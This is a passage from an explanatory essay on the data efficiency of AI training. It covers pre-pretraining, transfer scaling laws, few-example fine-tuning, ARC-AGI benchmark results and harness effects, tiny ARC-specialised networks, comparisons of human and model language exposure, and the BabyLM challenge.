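Qin and colleagues did their paraphrasing with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on far more text than any model in their experiment. Its paraphrases can add vocabulary, facts and phrasing that the small corpus doesn't contain, so the whole system has used much more text than the official count. Qin and colleagues also leave paraphrasing out of their compute figures. None of this is a problem for someone with two thousand medical reports and a good general model. But it makes their experiment a less clean measure of how much a learner can get from a fixed body of text than Kim and colleagues' distillation, where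 the teacher was trained only on the fixed text.

### Starting with patterns instead of language

Another approach, called pre-pretraining, is to train a model on artificial sequences before training it on language, in the hope that it will learn general skills such as tracking long-range dependencies. A program can generate as many of these sequences as needed, and they contain no facts about the world, so using them doesn't amount to giving the model extra text.

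In one version, published by Lee and colleagues in 2026, the sequences come from neural cellular automata. A program fills a grid with random symbols and creates a small neural network with random parameters. At each step, the network replaces every symbol based on its neighbours. Some grids freeze into simple patterns, so the program keeps only the histories that are hard to compress and writes each one out as a row of tokens. Another version uses strings made from 128 kinds of bracket, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later.

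Lee and colleagues reported that 164 million tokens of this kind improved a 1.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity by 5.7%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.06. A team working on the bracket strings had earlier found an improvement of about 2% in a 1-billion-parameter model.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested how robust these gains are by repeating one of the cellular-automata experiments with a 400-million-parameter model. They got an improvement of 5.4%, close to the original. They then changed the size of the random numbers that the model starts with as its representation of each token. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, more than the artificial sequences had, and with this change, training with or without the sequences gave indistinguishable results. The sequences seem to have been making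 up for poorly chosen starting values.

When the artificial stage came on top of the normal training, both kinds of sequence still helped models that had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of language, even with the best starting values. The benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens.

Extra compute could also have gone into more passes over the real text, so Stern and colleagues ran a second set of tests with total compute held equal. They gave every model 10¹⁸ FLOP and the same 100 million tokens of language, and used between 0% and 10% of the compute for artificial sequences. Loss was always lowest at 0%, when all the compute went into repeating the real text. Artificial sequences gave no advantage with plentiful text either, including in a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. A few benchmark scores rose at the smallest compute budgets, but in the runs with plentiful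 text, a short first stage on ordinary web text raised them by a similar amount.

Stern and colleagues also found that the models began to get worse at predicting the artificial sequences as soon as training moved on to language. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve their performance on language. A better schedule or a better kind of sequence might do more. For the methods tested so far, the saving in text is small, limited to tiny corpora, and easier to get by other means.

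### Whether the savings form a trend

These results could be read as a rate of improvement, since Kim and colleagues' standard recipe is essentially the practice Muennighoff and colleagues described 28 months earlier. The measured saving of 3.75× over that period means the data needed halved every 15 months or so, which is a tenfold improvement in about four years. At the extrapolated 5.17×, a tenfold improvement would take a little over three years. Both fit "tenfold every few years" rather well.

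But the papers use methods that were familiar long before 2023, including weight decay, ensembles and distillation. Kim and colleagues note that the best models on the small Penn Treebank collection had relied on ensembles and heavy regularisation. Developers dropped such methods when text became plentiful and compute was scarce, because an ensemble is a poor use of limited compute. The recent papers show how much data efficiency developers had been giving up, much as retuned versions of Rainbow did for Atari games. Slowrun entrants needed only weeks to reach 10×, which supports the same conclusion, because the science of learning from text presumably did not advance tenfold in that time.

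These savings are also limited, and a developer can make them only once. Enlarging a model can cut the text it needs by a factor of perhaps seven or nine, and repeating text can cut it by a factor of at most 16, on the most generous estimate.

Researchers could in principle keep finding useful changes to the network itself. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), the model reuses its computation for the previous token when it processes the next. At a fixed model size, it reached the same loss with 27% fewer tokens. Each token took 25% more compute in training, so the saving in compute was only about 10%, and using the extra compute to train a larger ordinary model worked about as well when text was plentiful. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) examines the same idea with repeated text and finds that it saves compute only when there are many different tokens relative to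 parameters, and increases compute use when there are few. A tenfold reduction in tokens would take more than seven improvements of 27% each, even if each kept its full effect when combined with the others.

We lack a series of measurements over time. To produce one, someone would have to train the network designs of 2019, 2022 and 2026, each with the training rules of its year, on the same 100 million tokens, tuning all of them for low loss with unlimited passes and strong regularisation. The experiment that swapped recipes and datasets comes closest. Its result suggests that newer recipes need about half as many tokens as those of six years earlier, but everything in it was tuned for compute efficiency. Slowrun could eventually supply such a series, because its text and reference curve stay fixed, but it would have to run for years after the entrants have used up the methods they already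 knew.

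## Learning a new task from a few examples

Pretraining tests such as Slowrun start with an untrained network, but most people who use AI start with a model that a company has already pretrained. They lack data for their own task, so for them sample efficiency means how many examples the model needs to learn that task.

A model can be given those examples in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on them, which changes its parameters. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt and doesn't change the parameters. For example, someone might paste in three customer complaints, each followed by the department that should handle it, and then a fourth with no department. A capable model adds the department for the fourth, but it keeps nothing from the examples once the conversation ends.

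With either method, the count of examples leaves out the data the model learned from in pretraining. A model that learns a task from three examples may already have been trained on trillions of tokens.

### How much task data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how far English text can stand in for computer code. They trained Transformers of many sizes to predict programs in the language Python. Some models saw only Python. Others first trained on a 24-billion-character collection of ordinary text and were then fine-tuned on Python. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python is scarce, it follows a simple formula:

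D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, the fitted constants are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. Pretraining has therefore replaced about 475 times as much Python as the developer had. The paper's graph shows roughly 1,000× for this case, so the formula, which is fitted to many runs, can be off by a factor of two for a single one.

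| Parameters | Python used for fine-tuning | Python replaced by pretraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 characters | 142 million characters | 475× |
| 40 million | 3 million characters | 216 million characters | 72× |
| 400 million | 300,000 characters | 342 million characters | 1,140× |

The saving in Python is large, but it required a lot of English text. In the first row, the text collection is about 170 times the size of the Python it replaced.

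A larger model needs less task data even when the method stays the same, as with the scaling law for pretraining. Because β is 0.38, a model would have to be about 430 times larger to replace ten times as much Python through size alone.

The English text may have contained some Python, which could have caused the original result. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models performed as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text, so Hernandez and colleagues deliberately mixed in that much. If hidden Python were the cause, this should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the effect was transfer from English.

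Pretraining doesn't always help. Models with a million parameters did better without it when trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that pretraining can "ossify" a small network, leaving it less able to absorb new information. They tested transfer only to Python and did little tuning for it.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a different formula to a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

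L = (A/p^α + G)/f^β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, G is the "transfer gap", and the exponents are new. More pretraining shrinks A/p^α towards zero but doesn't affect G, so beyond some point only examples of the task itself can lower the loss. On this account, pretraining can replace task data without limit only if the gap is zero.

Hernandez and colleagues also used their formula to guess why GPT-3 could learn from examples in a prompt. For a model of its size, pretraining on text would help as much as training on about 370 million characters of Python, and 300 characters of examples would multiply that amount by 2.8. They call the estimate speculative. It extrapolates by five orders of magnitude in data and two in model size, and it treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data.

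### A thousand solutions, or a single problem

In 2025, several groups found that pretrained models could improve a great deal after training on very few examples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,000 problems, chosen from a pool of 59,000, with worked solutions written by a Google model. The model's score on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53%, or one more problem solved.

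*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports training a small Qwen model, already specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. The model attempted the problem repeatedly and received a reward for each correct answer. Its score on a test of 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on 1,200 problems.

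A single problem can't teach a model that much mathematics. The paper attributes all but 8.6 points of the gain to the model learning to present its answers in a format the marking program accepts. The remaining gain is still surprising, but it is much less than a doubling.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more generally whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, although many attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right answer by flawed reasoning.

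But reinforcement learning can probably teach new skills too. *ProRL* (2025) reports that after much longer training, models solved some tasks that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. That training used a large and varied set of problems, though. The small-set experiments are better evidence of how little data it takes to bring out a skill than of how little it takes to learn one.

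### Puzzles with a new rule each time

A cleaner test needs tasks that the model can't have learned in pretraining. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, for this purpose in 2019. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a program that plays chess well after millions of games has shown skill, but not necessarily much intelligence.

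Each ARC task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, but the rule differs from task to task. It might be to let objects fall as if under gravity, or to delete everything except the largest shape. The system then gets a new grid and must produce the exact matching output, usually within two attempts. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, the average online worker in one study solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks.

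ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but has harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with simple games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the tests and keeps some tasks private for its official scores.

| Test | Date | Best verified score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
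| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The 0.5% is a later revision of the best launch score, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave as 0.37%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, both with ARC Prize's standard software.

ARC-AGI-3 scores mean something different from the others, because they depend on how many actions an agent takes. For each level it completes, the agent gets

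(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. This is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles, because each action in an unfamiliar game is a piece of experience. Computation between actions is free.

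### Why the scores rose

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 have risen from near zero to near-human levels. One explanation is that models now do much more computation for each answer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes the rise to this rather than to larger pretraining runs.

Astra's score can depend heavily on how much computation it uses and how that computation is managed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares several reasoning settings. With the standard software, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. The total cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model finished the games in fewer actions. Thinking before acting replaced some experience, as search did for EfficientZero in Atari games.

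The software around the model mattered even more. ARC Prize's standard version carries forward only the notes the model saves. Another version preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with that version, 37 points higher than with the standard one. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so better training can't explain the difference.

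OpenAI had already complained about this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old context tripled its score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3% and the official one as 7.8%, a fivefold difference, so OpenAI probably used another baseline. Chollet replied that it is fair to use settings open to every customer, but not software built around the benchmark. The distinction matters because, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with hand-made software scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

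Training on similar puzzles is another possible explanation. A developer can't train on hidden tasks, but it can commission or generate thousands that look like them. Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026) generated more than 2.3 million artificial ARC-like tasks to train the system described in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*. Large companies rarely disclose whether they do anything similar.

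The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on that genre of puzzle, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

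*PotARCin* (2026) found a similar drop in two open models between the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and another set, P-ARC. Kimi K2.5 produced the correct grid in 63% of cases on the public tasks and 17% on P-ARC, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 73% to 24%. Familiarity with the public tasks could explain the drop, as could harder rules in P-ARC.

The third possibility is that models have become better at generalising. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. It observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and planning moves in its own shorthand, and reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The official games were hidden, so memorised solutions can't explain this.

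These explanations could all be true. For example, a company could train a model on puzzle games and teach it a habit of testing hypotheses that also works on other unfamiliar problems. Whether that counts as generalisation depends on how far the habit transfers, and Witness suggests that in Opus 5 it transferred only partly. The effect of computation and software is the best established, because ARC Prize varied both while keeping the model fixed.

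### Small networks trained only on ARC

Very small networks provide a way to test how much general ability the puzzles require. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has 7 million parameters and no language pretraining. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The network receives the question, a first guess at the answer and a hidden state, which is a set of numbers for intermediate work.
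2. It updates the hidden state several times, each time using the question and the current answer.
3. It uses the new hidden state to revise the answer.
4. It repeats the last two steps up to 16 times.

TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Other developers have since tried variants and simpler designs:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TRM, 7 million parameters (2025) | 45% | 8% |
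| BDH-CQ, 150 million parameters (August 2026) | 29.5% | not given |
| Cognizant, 75 million parameters (September 2026) | about 76% | about 17% |
| Cognizant, eight such models together | about 80% | about 22% |
| STRM, a simpler version of TRM (November 2026) | 50.0% | 8.3% |

The Cognizant figures come from the company's announcement, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). They are for the public tasks, which developers can use repeatedly while adjusting a design, so they aren't equivalent to ARC Prize's verified scores. The STRM results in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) aren't official scores either.

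Cognizant's model is an ordinary Transformer with a few changes for grids. Each cell is labelled with its row and column, which preserves the two-dimensional layout. Training uses recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged copies of the puzzles. The network also learns to predict four cells ahead instead of one, which alone raised the ARC-AGI-1 score from about 70% to 76%. To solve a puzzle, the system generates candidate answers from several transformed views of it, discards those that break simple regularities in the demonstrations, and ranks the rest by the probability the model assigns them across the views.

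This model was not trained on any text, yet its score is about the same as the average online worker's 77%. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to learn new skills. On ARC-AGI-2, however, the best small system in the table scores 22%, far below the leading large model's 92.5%. Specialised training on a small scale doesn't explain the large model's score, although specialised training of a large model might.

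The small networks also learn from the demonstrations differently from a person or a chatbot. Cognizant included the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks in its training data, leaving out only the test answers. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that TRM and its relatives do the same. The network can therefore adjust its parameters to each new rule by training on the few demonstrations many times, in many altered copies. STRM trains for 100,000 epochs.

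*BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model that instead learns a new rule from its context, after training on a large mixture of ARC-style puzzles. The model scores 29.5%, well below Cognizant's 76%. The designs differ in many other respects, but the gap fits the idea that much of the small networks' success comes from training on the demonstrations.

A 50-million-parameter model in N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* solves 9.0% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks with a single direct answer. With further training at test time and 128 candidate answers from altered puzzles, the same model solves 47.75%. This procedure raises the score without using more demonstrations per task.

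These systems also now need much less computing time. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), training TRM took four H100 processors more than 48 hours, or over 190 processor-hours. Cognizant's fastest version reached about 44% on ARC-AGI-1, close to TRM's score, after 17 minutes of training and testing on one H100. If TRM's ARC-AGI-1 run also took about 190 processor-hours, processor time fell by a factor of several hundred in under a year. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, mvakde reports a similar score after an hour and a half on a consumer graphics card.

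mvakde describes the use of fewer altered copies as "more sample efficient", but as with the epochs in the ImageNet study, this saves compute, not demonstrations.

### From a score to a rate

Like Atari 100k, ARC compares scores at a fixed amount of data, so a rising score doesn't show how quickly the number of demonstrations models need is falling. A model that scored 3% with three demonstrations might have reached 90% with ten, or might still have failed with a thousand.

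Ratios between scores can be especially misleading on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls that model "20 times better than its predecessor" because the score rose from 0.43% to 7.8% in about three months. If both models had completed every level and differed only in speed, that 18-fold rise would mean about 4.3 times fewer actions under the squared formula. But the low scores probably came mostly from levels that the models never finished, which provide no action counts to compare. ARC Prize planned to stop agents at five times the human number of attempts. If that limit applied to actions, any completed level would earn at least 4%, so a total below 1% would mean that the model had failed most of the test.

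To measure the rate of improvement, researchers would need tasks with many demonstrations. They could give old and new models one, two, four, eight or more, and record how many each model needs to reach a set score, such as 80%. They would also have to keep the computation per answer constant and use rules unlike those in any training set. Existing ARC tasks can't show a tenfold improvement because they have at most six demonstrations, and going from six to one is only a sixfold reduction.

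## How much data people and models need

Arguments that AI learns inefficiently usually compare a language model with a child. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Some developers of open models publish exact figures. DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout 40 trillion, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong essay that takes the opposite view to Patel.

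| Assumptions | Person | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 million | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| High | 100 million | 100 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Some of these counts are in words and others in tokens, but a word is only about 1.3 tokens, so the difference hardly matters. The estimates for people are also fairly reliable. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web page by a critic of the AI industry, deliberately overestimates by assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, and still gets only 105 million words by the age of four.

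But the ratio doesn't measure sample efficiency in the sense used so far, because nobody has held performance fixed. Few adults can write programs in ten languages and also answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, and a model that can has learned things that a person's 200 million words didn't contain. Developers may also choose to train a model on far more text than it needs for any particular skill.

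The ratio of a model's training text to the language a child encounters has grown more than 10,000-fold because developers added text. Google's BERT trained on just over 3 billion words, about 30 times the 100 million that Warstadt and colleagues use as a round figure for a child. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20,000 times the child's figure, and Llama 4 Scout trained on about 40 trillion, 400,000 times the child's figure. The added text would have raised the ratio even if training methods had become much more sample-efficient.

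### Patel's case that progress came from data

Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the past few years. He thinks developers have mainly given models more and better data, covering more kinds of work. He counts reinforcement learning as part of this, because the developer in effect uses compute to turn the model's successful attempts into good examples.

This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so developers first pay experts to demonstrate each skill. Patel cites job listings from two suppliers of this training data, Mercor and Surge, which seek people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to complete example tasks, write marking guides and explain their reasoning. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may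 attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

Patel also cites an estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a public model's answers, but they can't copy training tricks that a company keeps secret. He argues that catching up would be harder if secret tricks mattered most. This is weak evidence, because methods also spread through published papers and staff who change employers, and several companies can find the same improvement independently.

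The spending on experts is better evidence, although it shows how much data developers find worth buying, not the minimum they need. The experiment that swapped model recipes and datasets also fits Patel's view, since it suggests that six years of better recipes only halved the tokens needed. No one has directly tracked the sample efficiency of language models over time, so "barely improved" is plausible but has not been properly tested.

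### Prior knowledge

The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. On this view, the teenager's fair counterpart is a pretrained model during fine-tuning, not a network that starts from random parameters.

Its best experimental evidence comes from a 2018 study by Dubey and colleagues, who measured how much people rely on prior knowledge in a simple platform game. A new player assumes at once that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and keys open doors. The researchers removed such clues one kind at a time:

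- They replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks.
- They added many distracting blocks, so that the important objects no longer stood out.
- They filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use.
- They made things that worked in the same way look different from one another.
- They turned the whole game through 90 degrees, so that gravity pulled sideways.

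Several of these changes slowed players substantially. When the researchers masked the main visual clues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising sequences of moves. An AI agent, tested on a smaller related game, was largely unaffected when the researchers hid what objects were or what they were for, because it had never used that knowledge, but it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

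Prior knowledge made people more than ten times faster in this game. The true factor is probably larger, because even in the hardest version players could still recognise shapes, find their way around and expect objects to persist. The result can't be carried over to language, and it doesn't explain how people acquired the knowledge. If they learned as children that keys open doors, the comparison with models has to include the data they took in then.

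Some of the knowledge could instead be inherited, which would make evolution a kind of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while *AI Learning Efficiency* gives about 700 megabytes. The figures differ mostly because of units. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and since there are only four possible letters, each takes two bits to store, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome has about one bit for every 25,000 synapses and can't specify the strength of each one.

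That means people can't inherit a copy of a trained network, but they could still inherit help with learning. A short description can specify how brain areas connect, how synapses change with experience and what an infant finds rewarding or interesting. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning. If he is right, part of the human advantage is a better learning method, and researchers could in principle find one too. The LessWrong essay agrees that innate drives such as curiosity probably help, but says evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find them.

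Patel also replies that evolution and childhood can't explain why pretrained models still need so much data to learn a new skill, because pretraining should already have made up for both. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language, but developers still buy large amounts of expert data for each skill they want a model to learn.

This objection is stronger for some skills than for others. The LessWrong essay points out that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. Models seem to need many more examples to do long professional tasks reliably. A fair test would count the examples that a graduate and a pretrained model each need to reach the same standard at the same job, but neither essay cites such a test. The LessWrong essay doesn't claim that the difference will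 vanish, and considers a future in which models remain 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely.

In the comments, Byrnes makes a similar objection about driving. He says that no existing general-purpose algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

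The essay attributes part of the problem to the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. The essay estimates a 60% chance that, with a much larger computer, a scaled-up version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari agent, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even if this is right, much of Byrnes's point still holds, because two years of driving is far more than 30 hours.

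### Sight, sound and touch

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to, while a text-only model has to work out meanings from other text. The LessWrong essay estimates how much information this adds:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres per eye, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second. The two eyes see much the same scene, so together they supply only about 1.2 times as much as one, or 12 million bits a second.
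2. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, so the total is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
3. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model, even without counting sound and touch. Patel, by contrast, estimates a person's whole sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a large text corpus. At 4 bits per token, the essay's figure for sight alone would equal 600 trillion tokens.

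The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because Patel is thinking of tokens in a model that handles images, each of which can summarise a whole patch of a picture, while the essay counts raw signals from the eye, most of which repeat those from a moment earlier. Neither method measures how much of the visual input is useful for learning, so the 15-fold figure is weak evidence that children have the larger training set.

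Patel and Byrnes both object that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that sight makes up more than 99% of the brain's sensory input. If so, a blind person loses nearly all the extra data in the calculation, with no general loss of ability. He adds that deafblind people are about as competent as others, except at tasks that directly require sight or hearing.

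This is a good argument against the volume of visual data as the explanation, but it doesn't show that only words matter. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks with people who respond. The LessWrong author thinks that sound, touch and the sense of body position might together add about as much information as sight, so a blind child would still receive a great deal. Patel also notes that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens, which would make the gap in language data wider than the table suggests.

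### Planning and brain size

Another explanation in the essay is that people may rehearse actions in a learned model of the world, as the agents that simulate Atari play do, while language-model training has no close equivalent. The essay cites Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game during training. The agent still needed a lot of human play to learn from, though, as the recordings totalled 2,500 hours.

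The brain may also need less data because it is large, with perhaps 15 times as many synapses as the largest current models have parameters. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, making a well-balanced model 15 times larger would cut the text it needs to about a quarter. Even infinite size would cut it only about 8.5-fold, as calculated earlier, so size can explain very little of the 75,000-fold gap unless brains follow a different scaling law.

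### BabyLM: training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has tested what models can learn from about as many words as a child hears. The Strict track allows up to 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows up to 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. In 2023, all entrants in these tracks trained on the same collection of text. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources suitable for children. Entrants can now choose their own text within the word limits.

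The rules have never limited compute, and at first they didn't limit passes over the text either. In 2024 the organisers found that entries with more compute scored higher. Since 2025, models may train on at most 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit by noting that children don't hear the same sentence hundreds of times and that long training runs favour well-funded groups.

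BLiMP, a test of English grammar, has been part of the challenge every year. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one that is slightly wrong. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%.

| Year | Winner of both tracks | BLiMP score, 10 million words | BLiMP score, 100 million words |
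|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 80% | 85% |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 81% | 86% |

The winner of the first contest, ELC-BERT, beat standard methods with a tenth of the text. It scored 80% with 10 million words, while the organisers' best baseline scored 75% with 100 million. Entrants found this improvement within months, as in the NanoGPT Slowrun.

Progress since then has been slow. Ten times as much text adds about five points, so the one-point gain from 2023 to 2024 would be worth about 1.6 times as much text. But that gain is close to the rounding error, and another 2023 entry, BootBERT, had already scored 86% with 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared winners from the first three years and found GPT-BERT still ahead on BLiMP.

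The limit on passes may hide some progress in 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that entries in at least one of the two text tracks beat the baselines, which included GPT-BERT retrained with ten passes. Gul and colleagues kept GPT-BERT as a baseline for 2026 and scheduled that year's workshop for late October, after Bazin and colleagues published their comparison.

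Overall BabyLM scores can't show a trend, because the organisers keep changing the tests. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that in 2025 they ranked language tasks separately from similarity to human behaviour. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, including a new one that the organisers announced shortly before the deadline. BabyLM therefore shows one big improvement over ordinary practice, but no clear yearly rate of improvement after that.

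The winners' scores can also make the gap look smaller than it is. In 2023, ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words, scored 0.74 overall, against 0.71 for Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. But the whole lead came from a test of whether a model applies grammatical rules rather than superficial ones. Researchers train the model on sentences that fit two rules, such as "contains an adjective" and "contains the word *the*", then test which rule it applies to sentences that fit only one. Llama 2 did better on the language-understanding tasks, by 0.84 to 0.78, even though it was only given examples in its prompt while ELC-BERT received further training on each task.

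Wilcox, one of the organisers, and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet in the way people do. Bazin and colleagues are less impressed, citing evidence that children process grammar like adults by the age of five, after about 50 million words. On a test of rarer constructions that linguists consider revealing, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It did little better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. GPT-BERT might have done better, because it usually beats GPT-2 designs, but a high BLiMP score clearly doesn't show that a model knows everything a five-year-old knows about grammar.

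Grammar is also only part of what people learn from language. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace some of the extra training on tasks with instructions in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model may therefore need more text than a person hears and reads in a lifetime before it can learn from a few examples.

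Some models in the contest have also been trained in ways closer to a child's experience. None of those trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025, and putting simpler text first hasn't consistently helped. Bazin and colleagues found that training on transcripts of speech to children worked no better overall than training on other text. In one comparison, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of these transcripts got the same BLiMP score as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Either these features of childhood matter less than people assume, or current networks can't make use of them.

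### Why the gap gives no timetable

Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, so it must be possible to learn from less data than today's models need, although an artificial system that did so might need much more computation per word. But the gap between children and models can't be used to estimate a rate of improvement, because that requires measurements of similar systems at different dates, and the gap compares two very different learners at one date. Nor does it indicate whether researchers will find a method that closes it next year or in fifty years.

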